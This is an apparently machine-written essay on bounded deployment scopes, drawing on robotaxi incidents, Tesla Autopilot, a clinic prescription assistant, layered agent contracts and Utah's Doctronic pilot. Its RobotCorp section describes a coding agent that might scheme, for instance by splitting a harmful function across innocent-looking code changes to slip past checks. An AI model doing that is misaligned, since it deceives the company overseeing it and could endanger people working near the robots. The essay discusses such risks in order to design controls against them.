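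Koopman and Fratrik see a benefit in narrow ODDs, since a vehicle with a limited domain may never have to deal with many of the items they list. Narrowing the domain works best for items that stay off the route. For example, a shuttle in a fenced hospital compound won't encounter a toll booth, so its developers don't need to train it to recognise one.

### Dividing a domain into smaller ones

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest splitting an ODD further into "micro-ODDs", each with its own assured backup guard. A guard that works everywhere must allow everything the vehicle might properly do, whereas one for a small domain can be stricter. In the hospital grounds, for instance, the shuttle's guard could limit it to 10 km/h and stop it whenever anything came within three metres. The same rule would make the shuttle unusable on the main road, where cars routinely pass closer than that.

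The evidence also becomes easier to collect, because engineers can test each guard under a small range of conditions. But every division creates another boundary to detect. If the designers split the route into three places, and each place by wet or dry road and by good or moderate visibility, they have twelve micro-ODDs. Selecting the wrong one might leave the shuttle with a guard that allows 40 km/h beside the hospital entrance.

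Whether dividing a domain is worthwhile depends on how reliably the vehicle can tell which part it is in. Mapped places are a good basis for the division because the vehicle can check its position in several independent ways. Dividing the domain by how pedestrians are likely to behave would be much harder to justify, because the guard would rely on the same judgement it was supposed to back up.

### Does safety need a given environment?

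UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the vehicle as a whole. According to Koopman and Widen, it takes its definition of a safety case from the British Defence Standard 00-056, so the case must argue that the vehicle is safe for a given application in a given environment. UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case.

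Koopman and Widen deliberately leave the environment out of their own definition, which requires a safety case to show that safety engineering has ensured the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. They still expect vehicles to have ODDs, but they object that the older wording leaves open who keeps the vehicle inside one. A pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather, so an aircraft's safety case can rely on the pilot's judgement. A driverless vehicle has to refuse trips outside its ODD by itself, and respond acceptably if torrential rain arrives despite a sunny forecast.

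Read literally, the older definition would accept a safety case for a shuttle that drives into floodwater, as long as the stated environment contained no floods. The claim would be constrained in Lee and colleagues' sense, and it would remain true even if the flood endangered passengers. Koopman and Widen in effect require an envelope-constrained claim, which also covers whether the vehicle detects the limit of its stated environment and moves to a safe state.

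Defenders of the older wording can cite Kelly's point that nobody can argue for safety without a context. A million safe trips in Arizona are little evidence that a car can drive safely on ice in Norway. Dropping the environment from the definition doesn't supply the missing tests, and it might encourage a company to claim more than it has shown.

They could also keep the phrase "given environment" and read it more broadly, as the target operational domain. That domain includes every condition the shuttle may encounter on its route, while the ODD includes only the conditions for normal driving. A flood on the route would then be part of the environment, and the safety case would have to cover how the shuttle responds to it.

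Koopman and Widen anticipate a reply of this kind. They argue that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading of a standard, so the standard should be explicit. They also doubt that anyone can fully describe the environment or assume that it will stay the same. A description of the shuttle's route written in the spring would not mention tram tracks that the city lays in the autumn.

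Their wider claim is hard to support because it covers conditions nobody has thought of, which also make hazard lists hard to complete. It is still easier to support than a claim that the shuttle can drive anywhere, because outside its ODD the shuttle only needs to detect the problem and stop somewhere tolerable. But detection may be the hardest part. Koopman and Widen give the example of yellow tape around an emergency scene, which a vehicle might classify as a harmless strip of plastic and so not begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

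For a vehicle without a driver, Koopman and Widen better describe what a developer must argue, but the older wording is still the better guide to what test results can support. A developer could follow both by giving measured accident rates only for the operational design domain (ODD) and arguing separately, with evidence from boundary tests and forced exits, that the vehicle behaves acceptably when it leaves the ODD.

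The same dispute arises over medical devices. Koopman and Widen observe that medical-device standards define a device's scope by its intended use. They add that an autonomous device would have to guard against uses outside that scope when no practitioner could reasonably do so. This applies to the clinic's assistant, because no clinician watches most of its conversations.

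## What driverless fleets show about bounded scopes

Robotaxi companies have been testing bounded scopes on public roads for several years, with passengers on board and no driver to correct a mistake. Much of the evidence comes from Waymo because it publishes the miles its cars drive without a person at the wheel. Its American rivals have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

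### 271 million miles on surface streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the differences and percentages, which imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
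|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, Waymo also adjusts for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

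Waymo did this analysis itself, though it uses legally required crash reports, lets anyone download the data, and has published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with existing traffic, not with a sober, attentive driver. The analysis doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The most impressive figure, the reduction in serious crashes, rests on about three crashes. Allowing for chance in that number alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

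An independent study also found that driverless Waymo cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes qualified, so judging a few of them differently would noticeably change the city results.

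These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than ordinary traffic within the scope where they have mostly driven. Waymo uses a safety case, not this comparison, to argue that the cars are safe enough. In the safety case it breaks down the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria before each release, so in practice it uses a hazard list inside a bounded scope. The comparison is also not evidence of safety on freeways, where Waymo had too few miles to analyse.

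### Closed lanes on the freeway

Much of what is known about Waymo's freeway problems comes from its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

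Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. On 8 June the company decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the cars and can change their software itself, so this kind of recall doesn't involve a garage.

Waymo's original report to NHTSA, filed on 17 June, described the remedy only in outline. According to the amended report of 2 July, Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available.

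The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the last three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

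On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a repair, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

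These cars were on roads that Waymo had approved, so a gate that checked only the type of road would have allowed all of these trips. Waymo could have written its scope to exclude closed lanes, and the incidents would then have counted as failures to detect the boundary. But the new wording would not have helped a car that failed to recognise the closure, or one that recognised the cones but gave priority to another danger.

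The return to freeways shows the risk of relying on a repair. Waymo's June and July filings describe what the new software does but include no test results. Whatever tests the company ran did not prevent eleven more incidents. Littlewood and Wright's advice to keep old failures in the record after a repair would have been sensible here.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents, but that is weak reassurance. Even if each incident had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the eleven did. The incidents probably weren't independent, since three happened on the same day, which makes the evidence weaker still.

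### Removing a road type from the scope

The episode also shows an advantage of a written scope. Waymo could stop using freeways without ending its service, and the DMV could restrict part of a permit instead of revoking it. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and cars there could still use other streets. Trips that had used a freeway would take longer, but they would now use the kind of road for which Waymo has its strongest evidence.

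Waymo removed all freeways from its scope, although closed lanes make up only a small part of any freeway network. The software was bad at recognising closures, but it could use a map to check whether a road was a freeway. When a developer has to reduce a scope quickly, the new boundary will tend to follow whatever the gate can check reliably.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driving in the rain came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect. Koopman and Widen's demand that a safety case cover what happens at the edge of the domain applies to this incident, because the car detected the danger but did not stop.

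That same day, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Cars then had to judge water depth in fewer of these places, because Waymo kept them away when flooding was likely.

The restriction was a stopgap. In a letter about the recall, NHTSA said the remedy was still under development and asked Waymo for an amended report once the company could describe it. Until a developer repairs the underlying fault, safety depends on the weather controls and maps covering every place where the fault matters.

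### When every car asks for help at once

A driverless car that stops because it is unsure may be safe by itself, but hundreds stopping at once can cause trouble. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

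Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that some waited far too long for a reply.

A small model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 500 cars each ask for help once an hour, or about eight requests a minute in total. During a power cut, each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. That would mean 100 requests a minute if no car had to wait, but the workers can't keep up, so a queue builds until about 300 cars are standing still, each for seven or eight minutes at a time.

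In this model, the fallback's harm rate rises because all the cars leave their normal conditions at the same time and depend on the same people, even though nothing is wrong with any single car or worker. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem. The clinic's assistant could fail in the same way if a drug shortage sent hundreds of patients to two clinicians on one morning.

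About ten cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had already stopped together in August 2023, blocking streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise blamed poor wireless connections during a music festival. The hospital shuttle's list of required conditions also includes a working data connection, and losing it would affect every shuttle in the area.

Stopped cars are a particular problem for emergency crews. That same month, San Francisco's fire chief said the department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. A car that stops in front of a fire station may lower its own crash risk but delay an ambulance that someone needs. A safety case that covers only collisions would leave out that harm.

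California has since given emergency officials a way to change a fleet's scope. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, officials can electronically request that a company direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Cars already in the area must leave and no others may enter, according to Sierra Daily News, and a company that violates the rule can have its permit restricted or suspended. The rule should keep more cars from arriving at a fire, but it will do less about a car that has already stopped in the way and is waiting for instructions from an overloaded control room.

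Programming cars to keep moving creates new dangers. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let a car stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it had built in features to avoid impeding priority vehicles. It seems plausible that these features contributed to the new hazard. One of the November 2026 recalls involved a similar fault, in which Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Waymo had fixed that fault in software before it filed the recall, according to Rivers.

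### Autopilot and a scope left to the driver

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. Tesla's manuals said that Autosteer, its steering feature, was for controlled-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but for years the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, found that Tesla had contributed to the crash by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The board had recommended such limits in 2017, after a similar fatal crash in the same state.

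NHTSA opened its own investigation in 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little information. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.
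- In 145 crashes, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched Autosteer off.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal Tesla crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It mainly criticized Tesla for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with few limits on how they could use the system.

The final totals don't show how many crashes happened outside Autopilot's stated scope. In a 2022 interim analysis, however, NHTSA connected the main cause of about a quarter of 106 crashes to conditions where the manual warned of limitations, such as roads other than motorways, rain or ice. Failure to enforce the scope was therefore a substantial part of the problem, but perfect enforcement would still have left inattentive drivers using Autopilot on motorways.

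Tesla in effect relied on the driver to keep the system within its scope. That is a poor plan for a consumer product that seems to work well on roads where its manual advises against using it, because every uneventful trip there gives the driver another reason to ignore the advice.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to add warnings and extra checks on drivers, including some for when Autosteer is used outside controlled-access highways, but it did not restrict Autosteer to those highways. NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate, after further crashes in cars that had received it.

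### Which premise failed

The cases are easier to compare when sorted by which premise of the bounded-scope argument each one undermined. Some could go in more than one row, and the case of the closed lanes is listed in more than one.

| Premise | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe inside its scope | Waymo on freeways, April to November 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes on roads that Waymo had approved |
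| The gate keeps the system in scope | Tesla Autopilot | Drivers could use Autosteer on roads it was not meant for |
| The fallback is safe | Waymo in floodwater, April 2026 | A car detected the water and slowed but did not stop |
| The fallback is safe | San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Cars waited at junctions for help from the same remote staff |
| The evidence fits the conditions of use | Waymo's return to freeways, June 2026 | The evidence for the repair did not predict the later incidents |

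This list includes only failures that people noticed, so we can't use it to estimate how often each premise fails. Regulators hear about a car in a construction zone because workers see it there, but when a car takes a slightly dangerous gap without incident, there may be nothing to report.

Fleet records also provide little evidence about the rarest harms. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would still have no fatal crashes in 271 million miles about 7 per cent of the time. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of the usual 95 per cent standard for showing that the fleet was any safer than human drivers.

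More miles would help estimate the risk of ordinary fatal crashes, but would help less with the risk of a failure that affects many cars at once. Waymo's cars run closely related software and can share a fault, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Waymo changed its fleet's scope on the day of the flood and updated every driverless vehicle within two weeks in June. It could spread a faulty update just as fast, and the miles driven before that update would be poor evidence about the crashes that followed.

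## Writing a deployment scope for language models and agents

A robotaxi company can describe most of its scope by place and weather, because its cars only drive. A general-purpose language model has no single use, so anyone writing a scope for it must first choose one.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessing a model for all its uses at once is intractable, because there are too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation avoids a similar problem through type certification, in which regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every kind of travel. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, even when several uses share a risk, because the source and consequences of the harm can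 differ.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an airliner can do little besides fly, while a model approved for renewing prescriptions keeps all its other abilities.

Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from driving and replaces roads and weather with five categories. The clinic's prescription assistant might have these entries:

| Category | What it covers | Entries for the clinic |
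|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Health, specifically repeat prescriptions |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people who label data or review outputs | Patients, clinicians, pharmacists, data labellers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise or spread | Chat window, patient records, model, pharmacy link |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, pregnancy, race, language and others | Elderly patients, pregnant patients, Spanish speakers |
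| Assets | Data, money, computing power and other things the organisation must protect | Patient records, the account that sends prescriptions |

Khlaaf uses these entries to find hazards. They don't settle which requests the assistant may handle. Assessors consider what could go wrong when the categories combine. For example, a skin-cancer classifier could miss a cancer because its training data include too few people with darker skin. This hazard combines a health application, an end user, training data and race. Assessors rate the probability and severity of each hazard, add mitigations, and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

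This is a hazard-list argument within a scope. Even with the application fixed, the broadest headings in the other four categories leave more than 5,000 combinations to search.

Protected characteristics are also more useful for finding hazards than for limiting the deployment scope. The classifier's developer could make a safety claim easier to support by excluding patients with darker skin, but those patients would lose the service. A developer who treats race as a reason to look for hazards is more likely to collect better data.

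Khlaaf also warns against equating safety with a system doing what its designers intended. A gate that limits the assistant to renewals ensures that it does what the clinic intended, but an intended renewal could still harm the man with undiagnosed kidney failure.

### Messages have no coordinates

The hospital shuttle can measure its position in metres and rainfall in millimetres an hour, so its engineers can set limits with a margin. Software can turn sentences into numbers too, but the distances between those numbers don't reliably reflect differences in meaning. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* that there is still no adequate measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle.

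"Could you do my water pills again?" and "Please reissue furosemide 40 mg" may be the same request, though they share no words. "I take one tablet a day" and "I take one tablet a day now" differ by one word, but the second suggests that the dose has changed. Meaning also depends on context. "The same as before" might refer to the patient's last prescription or to the higher dose she took before her doctor reduced it.

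Permitted topics also shade into forbidden ones. Suppose five patients write to the clinic:

1. "Please renew my blood pressure tablets."
2. "Please renew my tablets. They make me a bit dizzy."
3. "Please renew my tablets. I skip one when I feel dizzy."
4. "Please renew my tablets. Should I keep skipping one when I feel dizzy?"
5. "Should I stop taking my tablets?"

The first message is a renewal request and the last is a request for medical advice. Reasonable clinicians could disagree about the three in between, and that ambiguity in the rule limits how accurate any gate applying it can be.

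A safe renewal requires discussing side effects, so the clinic can't solve this by banning the topic. In Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, recent illnesses, other medicines and supplements before it renews a prescription. Within a single conversation, the assistant's scope therefore has to include taking a report of dizziness but exclude advising on it.

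### The domain a neural network responds to

Even a precise boundary may not match the model's strengths and weaknesses. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that a domain described in human terms is fundamentally different from the one a neural network responds to. People think of a road by its layout, weather and traffic, whereas the network receives arrays of numbers. In one of the paper's examples, an image recogniser labelled street art on a building as a bus. Few engineers would think to list murals as a driving condition, and conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be the hardest for the network.

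Ryan and McDermid warn that making the human description of the domain more detailed can create false confidence. They would use that description to design the system, then probe the trained network to learn where it actually works. Engineers would compare the described domain with the network's actual one and try to manage the gaps elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the network only if a gap were serious and they had no better remedy, partly because retraining can change the network's domain again.

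Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is, and their examples come from vision and driving. The same problem probably affects language models, which process text as numbered fragments of words. A renewal request means the same thing to the clinic whether a patient writes it in careful English or misspelt Spanish, but the assistant may handle one much better than the other.

The clinic could look for such gaps by rewriting each of 500 old requests in several ways without changing its meaning. If the assistant renews a prescription for one version and refuses it for another, the clinic has found a place where its written scope doesn't match the model's behaviour. This test would miss errors that the assistant makes in every version.

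### Six kinds of limit

A scope for a language model doesn't have to rely on topics. The clinic could limit at least six things, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Limit | Example | How the clinic could check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text only, up to 500 words | Software checks the format and length | A patient can ask for anything in 500 words |
| Topics | Repeat prescriptions | A model interprets each message | The model misreads a borderline or disguised request |
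| Users | Registered adult patients | Patients prove their identity when they log in | A relative uses a patient's account |
| Data sources | Clinic records and a prescription database | The software connects to nothing else | The records are wrong or incomplete |
| Tools | Record search and pharmacy link, but no web browser | The software offers the model no other tools | The model misuses a permitted tool |
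| Actions | Renew a listed medicine at an unchanged dose | Software compares each order with the list and the prescription | A permitted renewal harms the patient |

Only the limit on topics requires the gate to interpret what a patient means. Ordinary software can enforce most of the others. Some limits also depend on others. For example, the clinic can check an order against a patient's prescription only if it knows who the patient is.

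Limiting an assistant's data sources can reduce some risks and increase others. Blocking web access keeps it from encountering malicious instructions on a web page, but without access to blood tests it may renew a drug that a recent result shows is dangerous for the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic's pilot should depend on access to patients' existing electronic health records.

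Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials showing that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Doctronic's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that requires blood tests to be used safely. The AI can ask whether a patient has had the tests, but patients may forget or misunderstand the results. A scope should therefore specify the data an assistant must have as well as the data it may use.

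### A fixed list of actions

Suppose the clinic gives its assistant only four commands:

1. Look up the patient's record.
2. Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.
3. Pass the conversation to a clinician.
4. Send the patient a message.

The language model reads the conversation and proposes a command, which separate software checks and carries out. The renewal command has two fields, the prescription and the number of days. Before sending an order to the pharmacy, the software checks that the prescription belongs to the patient, is current and is for a listed medicine. The command has no dose field, so even if a patient persuades the model that doubling her dose counts as a renewal, she can get only her existing dose.

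A bounded scope is also easier to test. Utah's signed agreement lists 192 medicines and allows three renewal periods, which gives 576 combinations, and engineers can test them all. A patient with four listed prescriptions has only 12 possible renewals. By comparison, a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody could test all the sensible ones.

Utah's pilot gives some support for limiting a system's actions, which can work even when someone manipulates the conversation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that an outside team attacked Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities, but that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

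The fourth command is the weak point, because a message can contain anything. If the assistant tells a patient to double her dose, she can do so with the tablets she already has. The clinic could restrict the assistant to a few dozen approved sentences, but then the assistant couldn't answer many reasonable questions. A second model that checks each message would allow more flexibility but bring back the difficulty of judging topics.

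Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. One 90-day renewal may be safe, but ten on the same day would give a patient more than two years' supply. Doctronic proposes verifying identity early, so that patients can't use several accounts to collect extra medicine, and limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician. The software has to count renewals across conversations to enforce this limit.

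The entries in an action list also need to be right, because software that checks a drug against the list will apply an entry even if it conflicts with the written description of the scope. Doctronic's proposal describes its medicines as having low potential for abuse, but the list attached to the signed agreement includes a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The company's published list is two entries shorter and may no longer include the remedy.

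A short list of commands can still permit too much if the commands are broad. A coding agent whose only command is "run any program" has a shorter list than the clinic's assistant but can do far more damage. The clinic can keep its commands narrow because renewing a prescription takes only a few steps, but many agents are useful because they can handle tasks whose steps nobody has specified in advance.

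### Assume-guarantee contracts for agents

An agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, often with tools or a robot body. Bensalem and colleagues propose checking an agent in three layers, linked by assume-guarantee contracts. Under such a contract, a component guarantees a property as long as its assumptions hold. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

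In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone's rest. The layers work in this order:

1. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. It rejects a plan that omits the water, enters a room during rest hours or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
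2. The operational layer checks current conditions against the robot's operational design domain. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so the robot must drive slowly.
3. The functional layer monitors the robot as it moves. It makes the robot wait when a resident enters the corridor, and limits the force of its arm when it hands over the water.

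If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports the problem and the robot makes a new plan. The layers are separate because the information they need becomes available at different times. For example, when the robot makes a plan at noon, it doesn't yet have information about who will be in the corridor an hour later.

The operational layer also sets an autonomy envelope, Bensalem and colleagues' term for the robot's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may work before a checkpoint. This allows the scope to be narrowed without ending the deployment. If the clinic's prescription database went offline, for instance, the assistant could still collect information for a clinician but would lose access to the renewal command.

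The contracts also allow a calculation of overall safety. Suppose the user layer breaks its guarantee on 1 per cent of plans, the operational layer on 2 per cent and the functional layer on 1 per cent. The system meets its safety requirements only if all three guarantees hold, so it fails on at most 4 per cent of plans. If p_U, p_O and p_F are the probabilities that each guarantee holds, then:

Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 = 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.96

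This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. A developer who knows how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked can calculate the exact probability by multiplying:

Pr(safe) = p_U × p_(O given U) × p_(F given U and O)

Values of 0.99, 0.985 and 0.995 give a result of about 97 per cent. Either figure would be poor for a care robot, though many broken guarantees would hurt nobody. To show through the first formula that the system fails on no more than one plan in 10,000, a developer could aim for one failure in 30,000 for each layer. Establishing each layer's figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 90,000 independent plans without a failure.

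The layers may fail together if they use the same language model. In this calculation, overlapping failures make the first bound too pessimistic, because a plan that breaks two guarantees is still only one unsafe plan. But shared errors make the clinic's gate and assistant less safe, because one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these probabilities for language-model agents is an unsolved problem. Each step depends on earlier ones, and the same instruction can produce different plans. A developer who changes the model has to estimate the probabilities again. The calculation measures only safety, so a layer that blocked every plan would get a perfect score.

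Their claim that safe agents structurally require three layers is stronger than their argument supports. They acknowledge that one component could contain all three stages implicitly, so the dispute is partly about whether auditors can inspect each stage separately. An assistant without a body also has no movement to control. The clinic could still use the sequence to check whether a request is permitted, whether its records and pharmacy link are working, and whether the final order matches the prescription.

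Agents that communicate with other agents need a further check, because the user layer verifies that an authorised person made a request but doesn't certify messages from other software. Bensalem and colleagues want another layer to trace each instruction back to a verified human. If a patient's own AI agent asked the clinic for a renewal, a scope limited to "registered patients" would leave it unclear whether the agent counts.

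### Redrawing the boundary at RobotCorp

A scope also has to define which parts of the surrounding organisation belong to the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through this problem for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. The paper focuses on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions.

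Barrett and colleagues first considered general use of Gemini throughout RobotCorp, relying on a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. But that case covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which RobotCorp would not get with the model. They also took "severe harm" in that case to mean more than $1 billion in damage, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

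The researchers therefore narrowed the use to a coding agent for the product development team, but widened the system the safety case covered. The new boundary included the configured agent and its permissions, the checks on its code, protective measures in the robots, and monitoring for attacks on other company systems. It still excluded the base model as Google supplies it, the internet, and RobotCorp's corporate functions.

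If the safety case covers only the agent, it has to show that the agent won't write dangerous code. Widening the safety case to include the robot lets engineers add physical limits that no code can override, so a dangerous program need not injure anyone.

The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The researchers allocate half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming. The claim applies to a stated model version, its surrounding software and its permissions. After any of these is updated, the agent may propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new version passes validation.

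One of RobotCorp's controls resembles the clinic's list of actions. Software blocks any code that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement or change ticket. This won't prevent harm from a dangerous requirement. The agent might also spread a harmful function across several changes that look innocent separately, so the researchers propose analysing its whole history of contributions. They note that this control has no standard precedent, which makes it hard to know how well it should perform.

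The time limit restricts the claim to three months of the agent's work, but RobotCorp counts harm over the lifetime of the products that contain code the agent wrote. A robot could run that code for years after the company withdraws the agent, so the evidence has to cover conditions that may arise long after the approval ends.

Barrett and colleagues report that redrawing the boundary made a previously impossible safety case feasible, but much of the evidence for it doesn't exist yet. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on its controls. RobotCorp would still have to build those controls and show that they work.

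The exercise led Barrett and colleagues to recommend that AI developers supply safety cases their customers can use. They report that frontier developers don't currently provide such cases, so each customer has to construct its own. Railway and car suppliers already state the assumptions under which a component is safe and the installer's obligations. A similar document for the clinic's language model might specify which version the tests covered and what oversight they assumed.

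### Utah's permission for one use

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes Doctronic's pilot as the country's first state-approved program of its kind. But the agreement grants "regulatory mitigation only" and disclaims any endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI. Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules for 12 months, as long as Doctronic kept to the agreed use.

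*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived those requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Utah has since allowed other companies to take part, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic. Granting permission separately to each company is close to Khlaaf's principle of assessing each intended use, but a permission doesn't show that anyone has completed a full safety assessment.

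Doctronic's system confirms a patient's identity, prompts them for a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle, and checks that the names match. If the prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the system refers the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The agreement covers Doctronic's renewal process and excludes the company's other services. One of these is a general health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats by the time of Doctronic's proposal. A patient who can't get dosing advice from the renewal system might get it from another part of the same website. A safety case for renewals would not cover that advice, even if the patient saw both services as one.

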